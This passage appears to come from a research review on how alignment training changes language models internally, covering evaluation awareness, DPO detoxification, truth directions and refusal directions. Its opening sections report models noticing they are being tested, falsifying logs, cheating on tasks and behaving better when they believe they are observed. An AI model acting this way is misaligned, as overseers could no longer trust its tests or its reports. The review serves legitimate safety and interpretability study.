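OpenAI saw a pattern like Olmo's in its own training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked the reasoning model o3 through reinforcement learning on capabilities, a stage that included no alignment training. On alignment evaluations, the rate at which o3 remarked that a scenario was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The rate stayed at zero on capabilities evaluations, so o3 wasn't making the remark everywhere.

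Later training then made broader remarks, about graders and oversight in general, less common in some scenarios. In one where the model has a motive to falsify logs, the share of samples with such remarks fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between a late checkpoint of that stage and the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to mention the oversight. Much the same question remains open about DPO in OLMo 3.

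*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic selected features that had become much more prominent during alignment training and steered the model's activations against them. Suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content greatly reduced remarks about tests and increased misaligned behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a count of remarks because it links a feature that grew during alignment training to the model's good behaviour under test. It doesn't show which part of the training made the feature grow. A later system card, quoted by Ivanov, adds controls. Inhibiting one direction that separates testing from conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while inhibiting other evaluation-awareness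 directions or random ones had much smaller effects.

Anthropic has also tried to detect unstated evaluation awareness by translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

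Anthropic's newest measurement of evaluation awareness from model internals is for Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour.

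It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests than in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in agent safety tests and in comparable decisions in production at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the test substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate.

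*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it describes as very tentative, on Claude Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2. The experiment added a sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the added sentence reveals part of what the benchmark measures as well as the fact that it is a benchmark.

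## How preference training makes a model less toxic

Toxic language is convenient for studying what DPO does inside a model because base models produce plenty of it, software can score it, and the words are distinctive enough to look for in the weights. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed a simple explanation of how DPO reduces it. In a later patching experiment, the proposed mechanism accounted for only a small part of the reduction.

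Both studies bear on whether training removes a capacity or bypasses it. Training has removed a capacity if the network would have to relearn the behaviour to produce it, and has bypassed it if the parts that produced the behaviour still work but ordinary prompts no longer activate them. A bypass is probably much easier to undo than a removal.

### Value vectors

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2 Medium, a small base model with 24 layers, and focuses on its MLP layers. On 295 prompts that GPT-2 would continue with a particular swear word, these layers were mostly responsible for raising the word's probability.

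An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j m_j\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad m_j = \phi(\mathbf{k}_j^\top \mathbf{x}).$$

Each neuron $j$ has a key vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value vector $\mathbf{v}_j$, both of them fixed weights. The product of the key with the incoming residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ measures how well the two match, and the activation function $\phi$ turns the match into a single number, the neuron's activation $m_j$. The layer then adds $m_j$ times the value vector to the stream. Only the activations depend on the text. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 98,304 in all. (Newer models compute $m_j$ with an extra gate, but the sum has the same form.)

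If we ignore later layers, adding $m_j\mathbf{v}_j$ to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of a word with embedding $\mathbf{e}$ by $\exp(m_j\,\mathbf{e}^\top\mathbf{v}_j)$. Since $\mathbf{e}^\top\mathbf{v}_j$ does not depend on the input, we can list the words that each value vector promotes.

To find the toxic value vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. It reached 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, -1 the opposite direction). Several of these promote swear words, and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting a multiple of one of these vectors from the last layer cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 when the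 model continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse.

### The case for a bypass

The DPO step used 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation in each pair normally, and wrote the rejected one while a steering method guided by the same probe pushed it towards toxicity. After training on these pairs, the model's toxicity score was 0.208. It continued "You are such a piece of" with "work", but the swear word that GPT-2 wrote before training was still the third most likely continuation.

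The contrast within the pairs seems to reduce toxicity more than extra training on clean text alone. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) later used the same pairs on GPT-2 Small in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Training on only the clean continuations lowered the toxicity score on the pairs' toxic side from 0.282 to 0.237, while DPO lowered it to 0.151. The clean-only run is roughly the control that comparisons of public checkpoints lack, though the two runs may have differed in other settings.

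DPO barely changed the weights of GPT-2 Medium. Every weight matrix and vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But the activations of the toxic value vectors fell. Lee and colleagues attribute this to an offset, a slight shift in the residual stream at each layer that makes it match the toxic keys less well.

They traced the offset $\mathbf{d}$ to many small changes in earlier value vectors, most of which had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. These changes can still push the stream towards $\mathbf{d}$ because GPT-2's activation function gives a small negative number when the key doesn't match, and most neurons are in that state most of the time. A change of $-\mathbf{d}$ in a value vector, multiplied by an activation of -0.05, adds $0.05\,\mathbf{d}$ to the stream. Thousands of such contributions could add up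 to a useful displacement. The evidence for this part is a pattern of cosine similarities, not an intervention.

To test whether the capacity for toxic language remained after DPO, Lee and colleagues took the seven value vectors closest to the probe's direction and multiplied the corresponding keys by ten. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, slightly above GPT-2's original level, and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) didn't rise. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capacity rather than removed it.

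This is good evidence that the model kept its capacity for abuse after DPO, because seven untouched value vectors were enough to bring the abuse back without retraining. It is weaker evidence about how DPO works. Making the keys ten times as long makes the activations about ten times larger wherever the toxic vectors already switch on, perhaps far larger than they ever were in the original model. Lee and colleagues describe the scaling as enlarging the regions in which those vectors switch on, but in their formula, which leaves out bias terms, a longer key has a positive product with exactly the same states as before. Such a large increase in the activations of seven toxic vectors might make any version of GPT-2 abusive, and they don't report trying it on the original.

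It may also be unrealistic to expect any training to remove the capacity for toxicity entirely, since a model that can read a swear word presumably keeps some representation of it. Sepahvand and colleagues get closer to removal with a method that works directly on the activations. They train a small classifier to detect toxic text from the activation at each token, and they train the model to make the classifier fail while keeping the model's predictions on clean text close to the original's. On a sample prompt, this produced large changes in the deeper layers, concentrated on the toxic tokens, whereas DPO's changes were small and diffuse. Attempts to bring the toxicity back were generally less successful than after DPO, but some still partly worked.

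### Testing the explanation

If DPO works mainly by turning down toxic vectors, then turning down only those vectors in the base model should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this on four base models: GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

They applied DPO to each model, again with 24,576 pairs, and used the same 1,199 prompts to provoke toxic text. They scored the continuations with a classifier called Detoxify. Lee and colleagues used a different scorer, so the GPT-2 scores in the two studies aren't comparable. A new toxicity probe for each model reached at least 91% accuracy. Steering against the probe's direction lowered toxicity in all four models, so the direction influences what they write.

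Next, they recorded each neuron's average activation in the DPO model, over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They patched these averages into the base model for the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. In Llama, toxicity was 0.496 before DPO, 0.241 after it, and 0.488 with the 256 neurons patched. The normalised patching effect is

$$\frac{0.496 - 0.488}{0.496 - 0.241} = \frac{0.008}{0.255} \approx 0.031,$$

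or about 3% of what DPO achieved. The figure is 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2, the model from which the explanation came. A stricter definition of a toxic neuron, which requires a toxic word among the ten that its value vector most promotes, leaves only seven neurons in Llama and an effect of 2%.

Earlier versions of the same study gave different numbers. The first, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the reduction to dampened toxic neurons. A revision, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), put it at 4.9%. Both figures came from adding up changes along the probe's direction, not from patching neurons and scoring the text. The estimate depends heavily on the method, but in every version most of the reduction came from something other than dampened toxic neurons.

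The toxic neurons may matter more than the 3% figure suggests, for two reasons. Llama has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 256 of them make up less than 0.06%, and their effect is more than fifty times their share by number. The patch also measures only what the toxic neurons do alone, so it would miss an AND gate, where an effect requires both their dampening and some other change. The reverse patch, from the base model into the DPO model, could have revealed an AND gate, but Yang and colleagues didn't run it.

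### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, they measured how much each neuron's contribution to toxicity changed:

$$\Delta_j = \big(m_j^{\text{base}}\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{base}} - m_j^{\text{DPO}}\,\mathbf{v}_j^{\text{DPO}}\big)^\top \hat{\mathbf{w}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the probe's direction at length one. A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the neuron writes less in the toxic direction after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive value, depending on the model, and the others had moved the wrong way. The reduction within each layer is what remains after these two large, opposing totals mostly cancel.

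Yang and colleagues excluded the neurons whose activation changes increased toxicity. They grouped the rest by whether the value vector pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO.

| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change after DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
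| TN | Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Neurons in the last group promote toxicity even though their value vectors point away from it, because their activations are negative. For example, if a value vector has a projection of -0.5 on the toxic direction and the neuron's activation is -0.10, the neuron adds 0.05 towards toxicity. If DPO raises the activation to -0.08, the neuron adds only 0.04. The explanation by Lee and colleagues covered only TP neurons, but about half of the neurons in the larger models, and 87% in GPT-2, have negative activations.

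Patching all four groups into the base model greatly lowers toxicity. Yang and colleagues describe the result as replicating DPO. The table below gives the toxicity scores, with the fraction of DPO's reduction in brackets.

| Model | Base model | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | All other neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (24%) | 0.139 (121%) | 0.853 |
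| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.536 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.686 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.138 (117%) | 0.611 |

The patch reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, and less in Llama and Gemma. (In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also report Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its two percentages to 18% and 129%.) A faithful copy of DPO's changes would produce the same score as DPO, so a percentage above 100% doesn't indicate a better match.

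The patched models also differ from the DPO models in how well they predict ordinary text. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 1.94 to 2.69, more than doubling the perplexity itself, while patching the four groups left log perplexity at 1.94.

The four groups don't contribute evenly either. Yang and colleagues patched them cumulatively, in the order TP, AN, TN, AP. In Llama, toxicity fell by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113 at successive steps, although the groups are about the same size. The large drop for AP may partly reflect its being patched last, because each group's effect probably depends on which others are already patched. Only patching them in other orders would show how much of the 0.113 is due to AP.

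### The selection problem

The four groups together contain exactly the neurons that moved in the helpful direction, sorted by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and by the sign of the activation. Since DPO barely changed the value vectors, a positive $\Delta_j$ implies that the activation fell if the vector points towards toxicity and rose if it points away. The pattern in the "Change after DPO" column therefore follows from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons and isn't a separate discovery about DPO.

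Selecting neurons this way can produce a large effect from noise alone. If training nudged each of Llama's 458,752 neurons by one unit along the toxic direction, up or down at random, the nudges would nearly cancel, typically leaving a net change of about 700 units in either direction. But keeping only the half that lowered toxicity would give about 229,000 units of reduction to patch in.

Across all neurons in the four models, the correlation between how much DPO changed a neuron's activation and how closely the neuron aligned with the toxicity probe was only 0.001 to 0.004. Yang and colleagues call the changes largely random, which may be too strong. Sepahvand and colleagues measured the size of the changes regardless of sign and found that DPO most altered the neurons that were strongly aligned with the toxic direction or strongly opposed to it. A correlation that uses signed changes can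 miss this U-shaped pattern. Still, large changes in these neurons reduce toxicity only if more of them push the model away from the toxic direction than toward it.

Patching the other neurons, the ones that had moved the wrong way, raised toxicity in all four models. So the sign of $\Delta_j$ predicts the direction of a real effect on the text, which supports the probe. But the DPO model contains both sets of changes. In Gemma, the four groups lower toxicity by 0.228 and the other neurons raise it by 0.198. If these effects added up, patching every neuron would lower toxicity by 0.030, about an eighth of what DPO achieved. They may well not add up, and DPO changed the attention layers too. Patching all the MLP neurons at once would have shown how much of DPO's effect passes through them, but Yang and colleagues don't report that test. They also don't report patching a random set of neurons,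 or a comparison with a model trained on something unrelated whose neurons were sorted in the same way.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem on a related task, the refusal of harmful requests. They ranked neurons by how much DPO had changed their activations in either direction, and patched the top 20,000, roughly 3 to 6% of the total. As a control, patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. They report that the top neurons recover over 90% of DPO's safety. On their main benchmark, the patch recovered about 102% of the gap between the SFT and DPO models in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. They also note that patching enough neurons will always restore the aligned behaviour, so patching half the network, as Yang and colleagues did, proves much less than patching 5%.

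Chen and colleagues allowed DPO only to rescale MLP activations, so any effect in their models had to come from MLP neurons. Their result doesn't show that the effect of ordinary DPO is equally concentrated, or that detoxification works like refusal. The words that their top safety neurons promote had no recognisable connection to safety, so a search for neurons that promote safety-related words would have missed them. On this point, their result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues.

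### What averages leave out

For each new token, Chen and colleagues ran the DPO model on the text so far and copied its activations into the patched model, which then wrote the token. Yang and colleagues instead patched in a single average activation per neuron, which loses the information about when the neuron fires.

Suppose that a toxic neuron has an activation of 5 just before a swear word and 0 at the other 19 positions, and that DPO reduces the spike to 3. The neuron's average activation falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If the patch holds the neuron at 0.15 at every position, the spike falls by 4.85, more than twice DPO's reduction of 2. If the patch instead subtracts the average change of 0.10 from the neuron's activation at each position, the spike falls by only 0.10. The 3% for Llama could therefore be too high with the first kind of patch and far too low with the second.

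Yang and colleagues describe setting activations to the averages, which suggests that they held them fixed. If so, more than half of Llama's MLP neurons would have stopped responding to the text when all four groups were patched, and it would be surprising that log perplexity stayed at 1.94. The 256-neuron result matters most for the original explanation, and repeating that test token by token would remove the doubt.

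Using a single toxic direction also affects how neurons are sorted into groups. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, which roughly correspond to curses, mild insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on at least one other, so a neuron in a helpful group for one kind of abuse can be in a harmful group for another.

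### Editing activations without DPO

Yang and colleagues then tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using anything from the DPO model, which gets around part of the selection problem. They regrouped the neurons by the orientation of the value vector and the sign of the activation in the base model alone. In each group they took the 55% of neurons ranked highest by similarity to the probe, and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The rule for all four groups fits in one line:

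$$m_j \;\to\; m_j - 0.01\,|m_j|\,\operatorname{sign}(\mathbf{v}_j^\top \hat{\mathbf{w}}).$$

Each edited neuron then contributes slightly less to the toxic direction. The method amounts to steering against the probe, with the steering spread across many neurons in proportion to their activity.

| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, editing | F1, base model | F1, DPO | F1, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
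| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

Editing reduces toxicity as much as DPO does in Llama and more than DPO does in the other three models. Replacing the probe with the difference between the embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words also reduces toxicity, but by less than DPO in all four models at the same setting. Very small changes spread over many neurons are therefore enough to detoxify a model as much as DPO does, which makes a distributed explanation of DPO plausible. This doesn't show that DPO works this way, because editing moves every selected neuron in the helpful direction, while DPO moved barely more than half of them that way.

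How much the editing harms language quality depends on the measure. Log perplexity hardly changes, and in Llama it ends up at 1.96, better than the 2.69 after DPO. F1, which measures how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones, falls in every model, and in Llama it falls by 13%, compared with 2% for DPO. Stronger edits lower both toxicity and F1 further. With 80% of the neurons edited, Llama's toxicity drops to 0.045 and its F1 to 0.186. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, whereas F1 is computed on text the model generates, so the editing may do harm that only shows when the model has to continue from its own words.

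## What chat training does to knowledge, truth and refusal

The toxicity experiments followed one behaviour through one alignment step. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares base models, versions with only SFT, and finished chat models, which developers call "instruct" versions. It mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The paper concludes that chat training leaves factual knowledge and the representation of truth much as pretraining made them, but changes the direction that controls refusal. The evidence about knowledge and truth is good for simple facts. The evidence on refusal is more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, and the paper can't attribute any change to a particular alignment step because of the models it compares.

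### The first cross-model patches

Du and colleagues relied partly on cross-model patching, which others had developed to study ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why training on arithmetic makes a language model better at remembering which object is in which box. The prompts placed seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ended with something like "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, an early base model from Meta, named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, while Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on chatbot conversations, scored 67%.

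In the base model, a circuit of 72 attention heads scored 66% by itself, with every other head's output replaced by average values. The same 72 heads scored 72 to 73% in the arithmetic models, close to 90% of the full models' score. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. Fine-tuning had therefore kept the old circuit, but it had also added to it, since a new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads.

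To find out what had improved, they patched the outputs of one group of heads at a time from an arithmetic model into the base model. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. This is limited evidence that those heads themselves improved, because they write the answer almost directly to the output, so patching them also copies the effects of whatever earlier improvements fed into them. Patching the earlier heads that pass along the object's position in the text also raised accuracy substantially.

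Arithmetic training isn't an alignment step, and tracking boxes is a single task. Prakash and colleagues note that concurrent work by Jain and colleagues, on more artificial transformers, also found that fine-tuning rarely alters what models learn in pretraining.

### Knowledge

Du and colleagues began with pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Before each statement they put four solved examples, two true and two false, so that the model would answer TRUE or FALSE. They patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer $l$ and position $i$ at a time, and recorded

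$$M_i^l = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}.$$

A high value means this one activation was enough to push the model towards calling the false statement true. Averaging the values over pairs shows where the patch matters. In all the models, the effects were concentrated at the city, the country and the last token of the prompt. The country is the same in both statements, so a patch there can only work by carrying information about the city that the model has already moved to that position.

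The maps barely differ between versions of a model. Across seven datasets, the correlation between the base and instruct maps of Llama ranged from 0.981 to 0.998, and between the base and SFT maps from 0.979 to 0.998. One of the datasets consists of facts taken from the SFT training data, so the maps are similar even for facts that the training covered. The figures for Mistral are similar, except for a correlation of -0.08 on negated Spanish translations. The Mistral SFT model did poorly on that task even without patching, calling most false statements true.

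These correlations are less precise than they look. Before computing them, Du and colleagues divided each map's range into 20 equal bins and set everything in the lower ten to zero. This erases small differences, and the many cells that are zero in both maps raise the correlation. Individual cells still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task itself also produces some of the agreement. Patching the city's tokens in the first layers is almost the same as retyping the city's name, and patching the last token in the last layers is almost the same as copying the answer, so any model that can do the task should show effects in both places. A comparison with an unrelated model would show how much of the 0.98 comes from the models' shared origin. The maps are good evidence that chat training didn't reroute the information, but the researchers claim more than that when they call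 these places "storage locations".

Du and colleagues then took the true-statement activations from one model and wrote them into the other model's run on the false statement. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed to shift the base model's answer. They infer that the old representations of knowledge still work after chat training, and that chat training adds new ones that the base model can't use.

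The first inference is fairly safe, but the second is less certain, because a model assembled from two checkpoints can fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In Laubrock's study of authorship judgments, the SFT version of Apertus, an open model, scored -0.04 on a measure of how well its answers separated human from AI texts, and the base version scored higher. When the base model received the SFT model's activations from the positions after the text, its score fell to -0.48, far below both models' own scores. A failed patch from tuned to base could likewise come from a mismatch between the two checkpoints. Du and colleagues present the cross-model results as heat maps without a success rate, so it's hard to tell how often or how badly the patches failed.

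### Truth

For truth, the researchers computed the difference-in-means direction between true and false statements in each model. The directions from the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama were very similar. The researchers then tested whether the base model's direction worked as a probe and as a steering vector in the tuned models. They always built the direction from five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

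To score steering, let $d$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ on false statements before steering, and $\tilde{d}$ the same average afterwards. The effect is $(\tilde{d} - d)/(1 - d)$, the fraction of the possible change that steering achieved. If steering moves the average from -0.8 to +0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. For true statements, the target is -1 instead of 1. The results for the instruct version of Llama are as follows.

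| Test statements | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
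| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On five of the six datasets, the base model's direction steers the instruct model slightly better than the instruct model's own direction does. The gaps are even smaller for Llama's SFT version, and the results for Mistral's instruct version are similar. These results are stronger evidence than the knowledge maps because they come from interventions and because the task doesn't guarantee that a direction from one model will control another.

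The truth direction seems to come from pretraining. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. All four scored 1.0 with the pretrained weights, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights, where guessing would score 0.5.

Wording alone usually can't explain the probes' success either. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes on two Llama 2 models with a classifier that sees only the words. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the word classifier scored at chance on negated Spanish translations, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. But when trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07. A score that low means the probe had learned something like "the bigger number comes first". The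 six datasets in the table don't include number comparisons.

The truth direction also doesn't cover every case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that telling the model in the prompt to judge whether a statement is correct can make the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without that instruction. Chat training also changes how models represent at least one kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth could detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. So the preserved direction concerns plain statements of fact, and a lie detector built on a base model shouldn't be expected to detect every kind of dishonesty in a chat model.

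Du and colleagues also tried to explain why chat models tend to be overconfident. They compared "entropy neurons", last-layer neurons that adjust how spread out the output probabilities are, before and after chat training. At least eight of the top ten were the same, so they conclude that these neurons don't account for the change in confidence. However, they identified the neurons from the weights alone, and DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 shows that activations can change a lot even when the weights barely change.

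### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each version of Llama and applied it to the others, removing it on 100 harmful prompts and adding it on 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

| Model | Prompts | No intervention | Instruct direction | SFT direction | Base direction |
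|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
| Instruct | Harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| SFT | Harmful, direction removed | 99% | – | 79% | 99% |
| SFT | Harmless, direction added | 1% | – | 100% | 85% |
| Base | Harmful, direction removed | 21% | – | – | 17% |
| Base | Harmless, direction added | 1% | – | – | 59% |

Du and colleagues say that chat training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction is of little use afterwards. The two rows for the instruct model support this, but the rows for the SFT model don't. Adding the base direction makes the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, a higher rate than it produces in the base model. Removing the base direction from the SFT model has no effect, but removing the SFT model's own direction still leaves 79% of refusals in place, so the first result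 isn't very informative.

A small overlap between the directions could produce both results. Let $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ be the base direction and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ the direction that the tuned model uses to refuse, both at length one, with cosine similarity $c$. Adding $\alpha\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ moves an activation by $\alpha c$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. Ablating $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ from an activation $a\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ leaves, along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$,

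$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\big(a\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \hat{\mathbf{b}}\hat{\mathbf{b}}^\top a\hat{\mathbf{r}}\big) = a(1 - c^2).$$

With $c = 0.2$, a fifth of what the experimenter adds pushes towards refusal, but ablation removes only 4% of the push already there. A model that refuses at a slight push would then refuse when the direction is added, but removing the direction would hardly change its behavior. Du and colleagues do suggest that the SFT model is unusually prone to refusing. They also added each direction at its original length, so a longer multiple of the base direction might have had more effect on the instruct model than the 8% in the table.

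The scoring may also have affected the results. Du and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it opened with any phrase on a list. The list includes "I don't" and "I am not", which could also open a confused answer.

Results differ in other model families. In the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 85% to 13%, while removing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. The base direction therefore produced about nine-tenths of the reduction, though Du and colleagues count this as a failure to transfer. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction cut refusals only from 98% to 87%, while removing the chat model's own direction eliminated them.

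### Siblings instead of stages

The table can't show whether refusal takes shape during SFT and shifts again in later steps, because the instruct models weren't trained from the SFT models. The SFT version of Llama comes from Tulu, a separate post-training project that started from Meta's base model. Meta post-trained its own instruct model with other data and settings. The SFT version of Mistral also uses Tulu data and isn't an ancestor of the official instruct model. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced the instruct model's tendency to refuse, but with these models they can't tell an effect of DPO from a difference between two training recipes.

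Two teams separately trained the same base model, and the refusal direction from one resulting model reduces the other's refusal rate from 98% to 36%. The shared base may explain this, or the two teams may have used similar example refusals.

Tracing how training changed a model requires checkpoints from successive stages of that model's training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that most releases, including Llama 3, don't provide them, but OLMo 2 does. Even with these checkpoints, the effect of each stage can differ between models. In the same paper, SFT narrowed the range of stories that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would write more than DPO did, while the reverse was true for the 13-billion-parameter version.

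In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tracked the refusal direction across the released checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its refusal direction made almost no difference. By the end of SFT, the model refused nearly everything harmful and had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed closely aligned with the final one through DPO and RLVR. Ablation was much less effective at the SFT checkpoint than later, and Du and colleagues saw the same weakness in the Tulu model. Labunets warns that comparing these checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of any one stage.

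Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The refusal directions of the base and instruct models had a cosine similarity of 0.155, which is very low, though about twice a matched chance baseline. Noise in the estimates can't explain the low similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The similarity stayed flat through the last stage of pretraining, so the base model wasn't gradually approaching the instruct model's direction.

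The directions that represent moral content, by contrast, had settled by the end of pretraining. SFT rotated them by about 40 degrees, and DPO and reinforcement learning then left them unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that chat training inherits moral representations but builds refusal afresh. This matches the contrast that Du and colleagues draw between truth and refusal, this time in a model with a known lineage. One part of the evidence is weak because a probe for moral content scored 100% at every checkpoint, so it couldn't show any improvement.

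To test what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping only the moral component produced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments but 24% of its effect on refusal. With only 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the difference between these effects includes zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral component affected both about equally, so the separation doesn't hold in every model.

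### Refusal before chat training

The base model in the table already refuses 21% of harmful prompts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, had found much higher rates. They gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and the first LLaMA, which refused 48% on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90%. They note that small changes to the prompt can alter these rates a lot. They then took the refusal direction from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma and applied it to the base versions. Adding it made the base models refuse far more, and ablating it almost eliminated their refusals.

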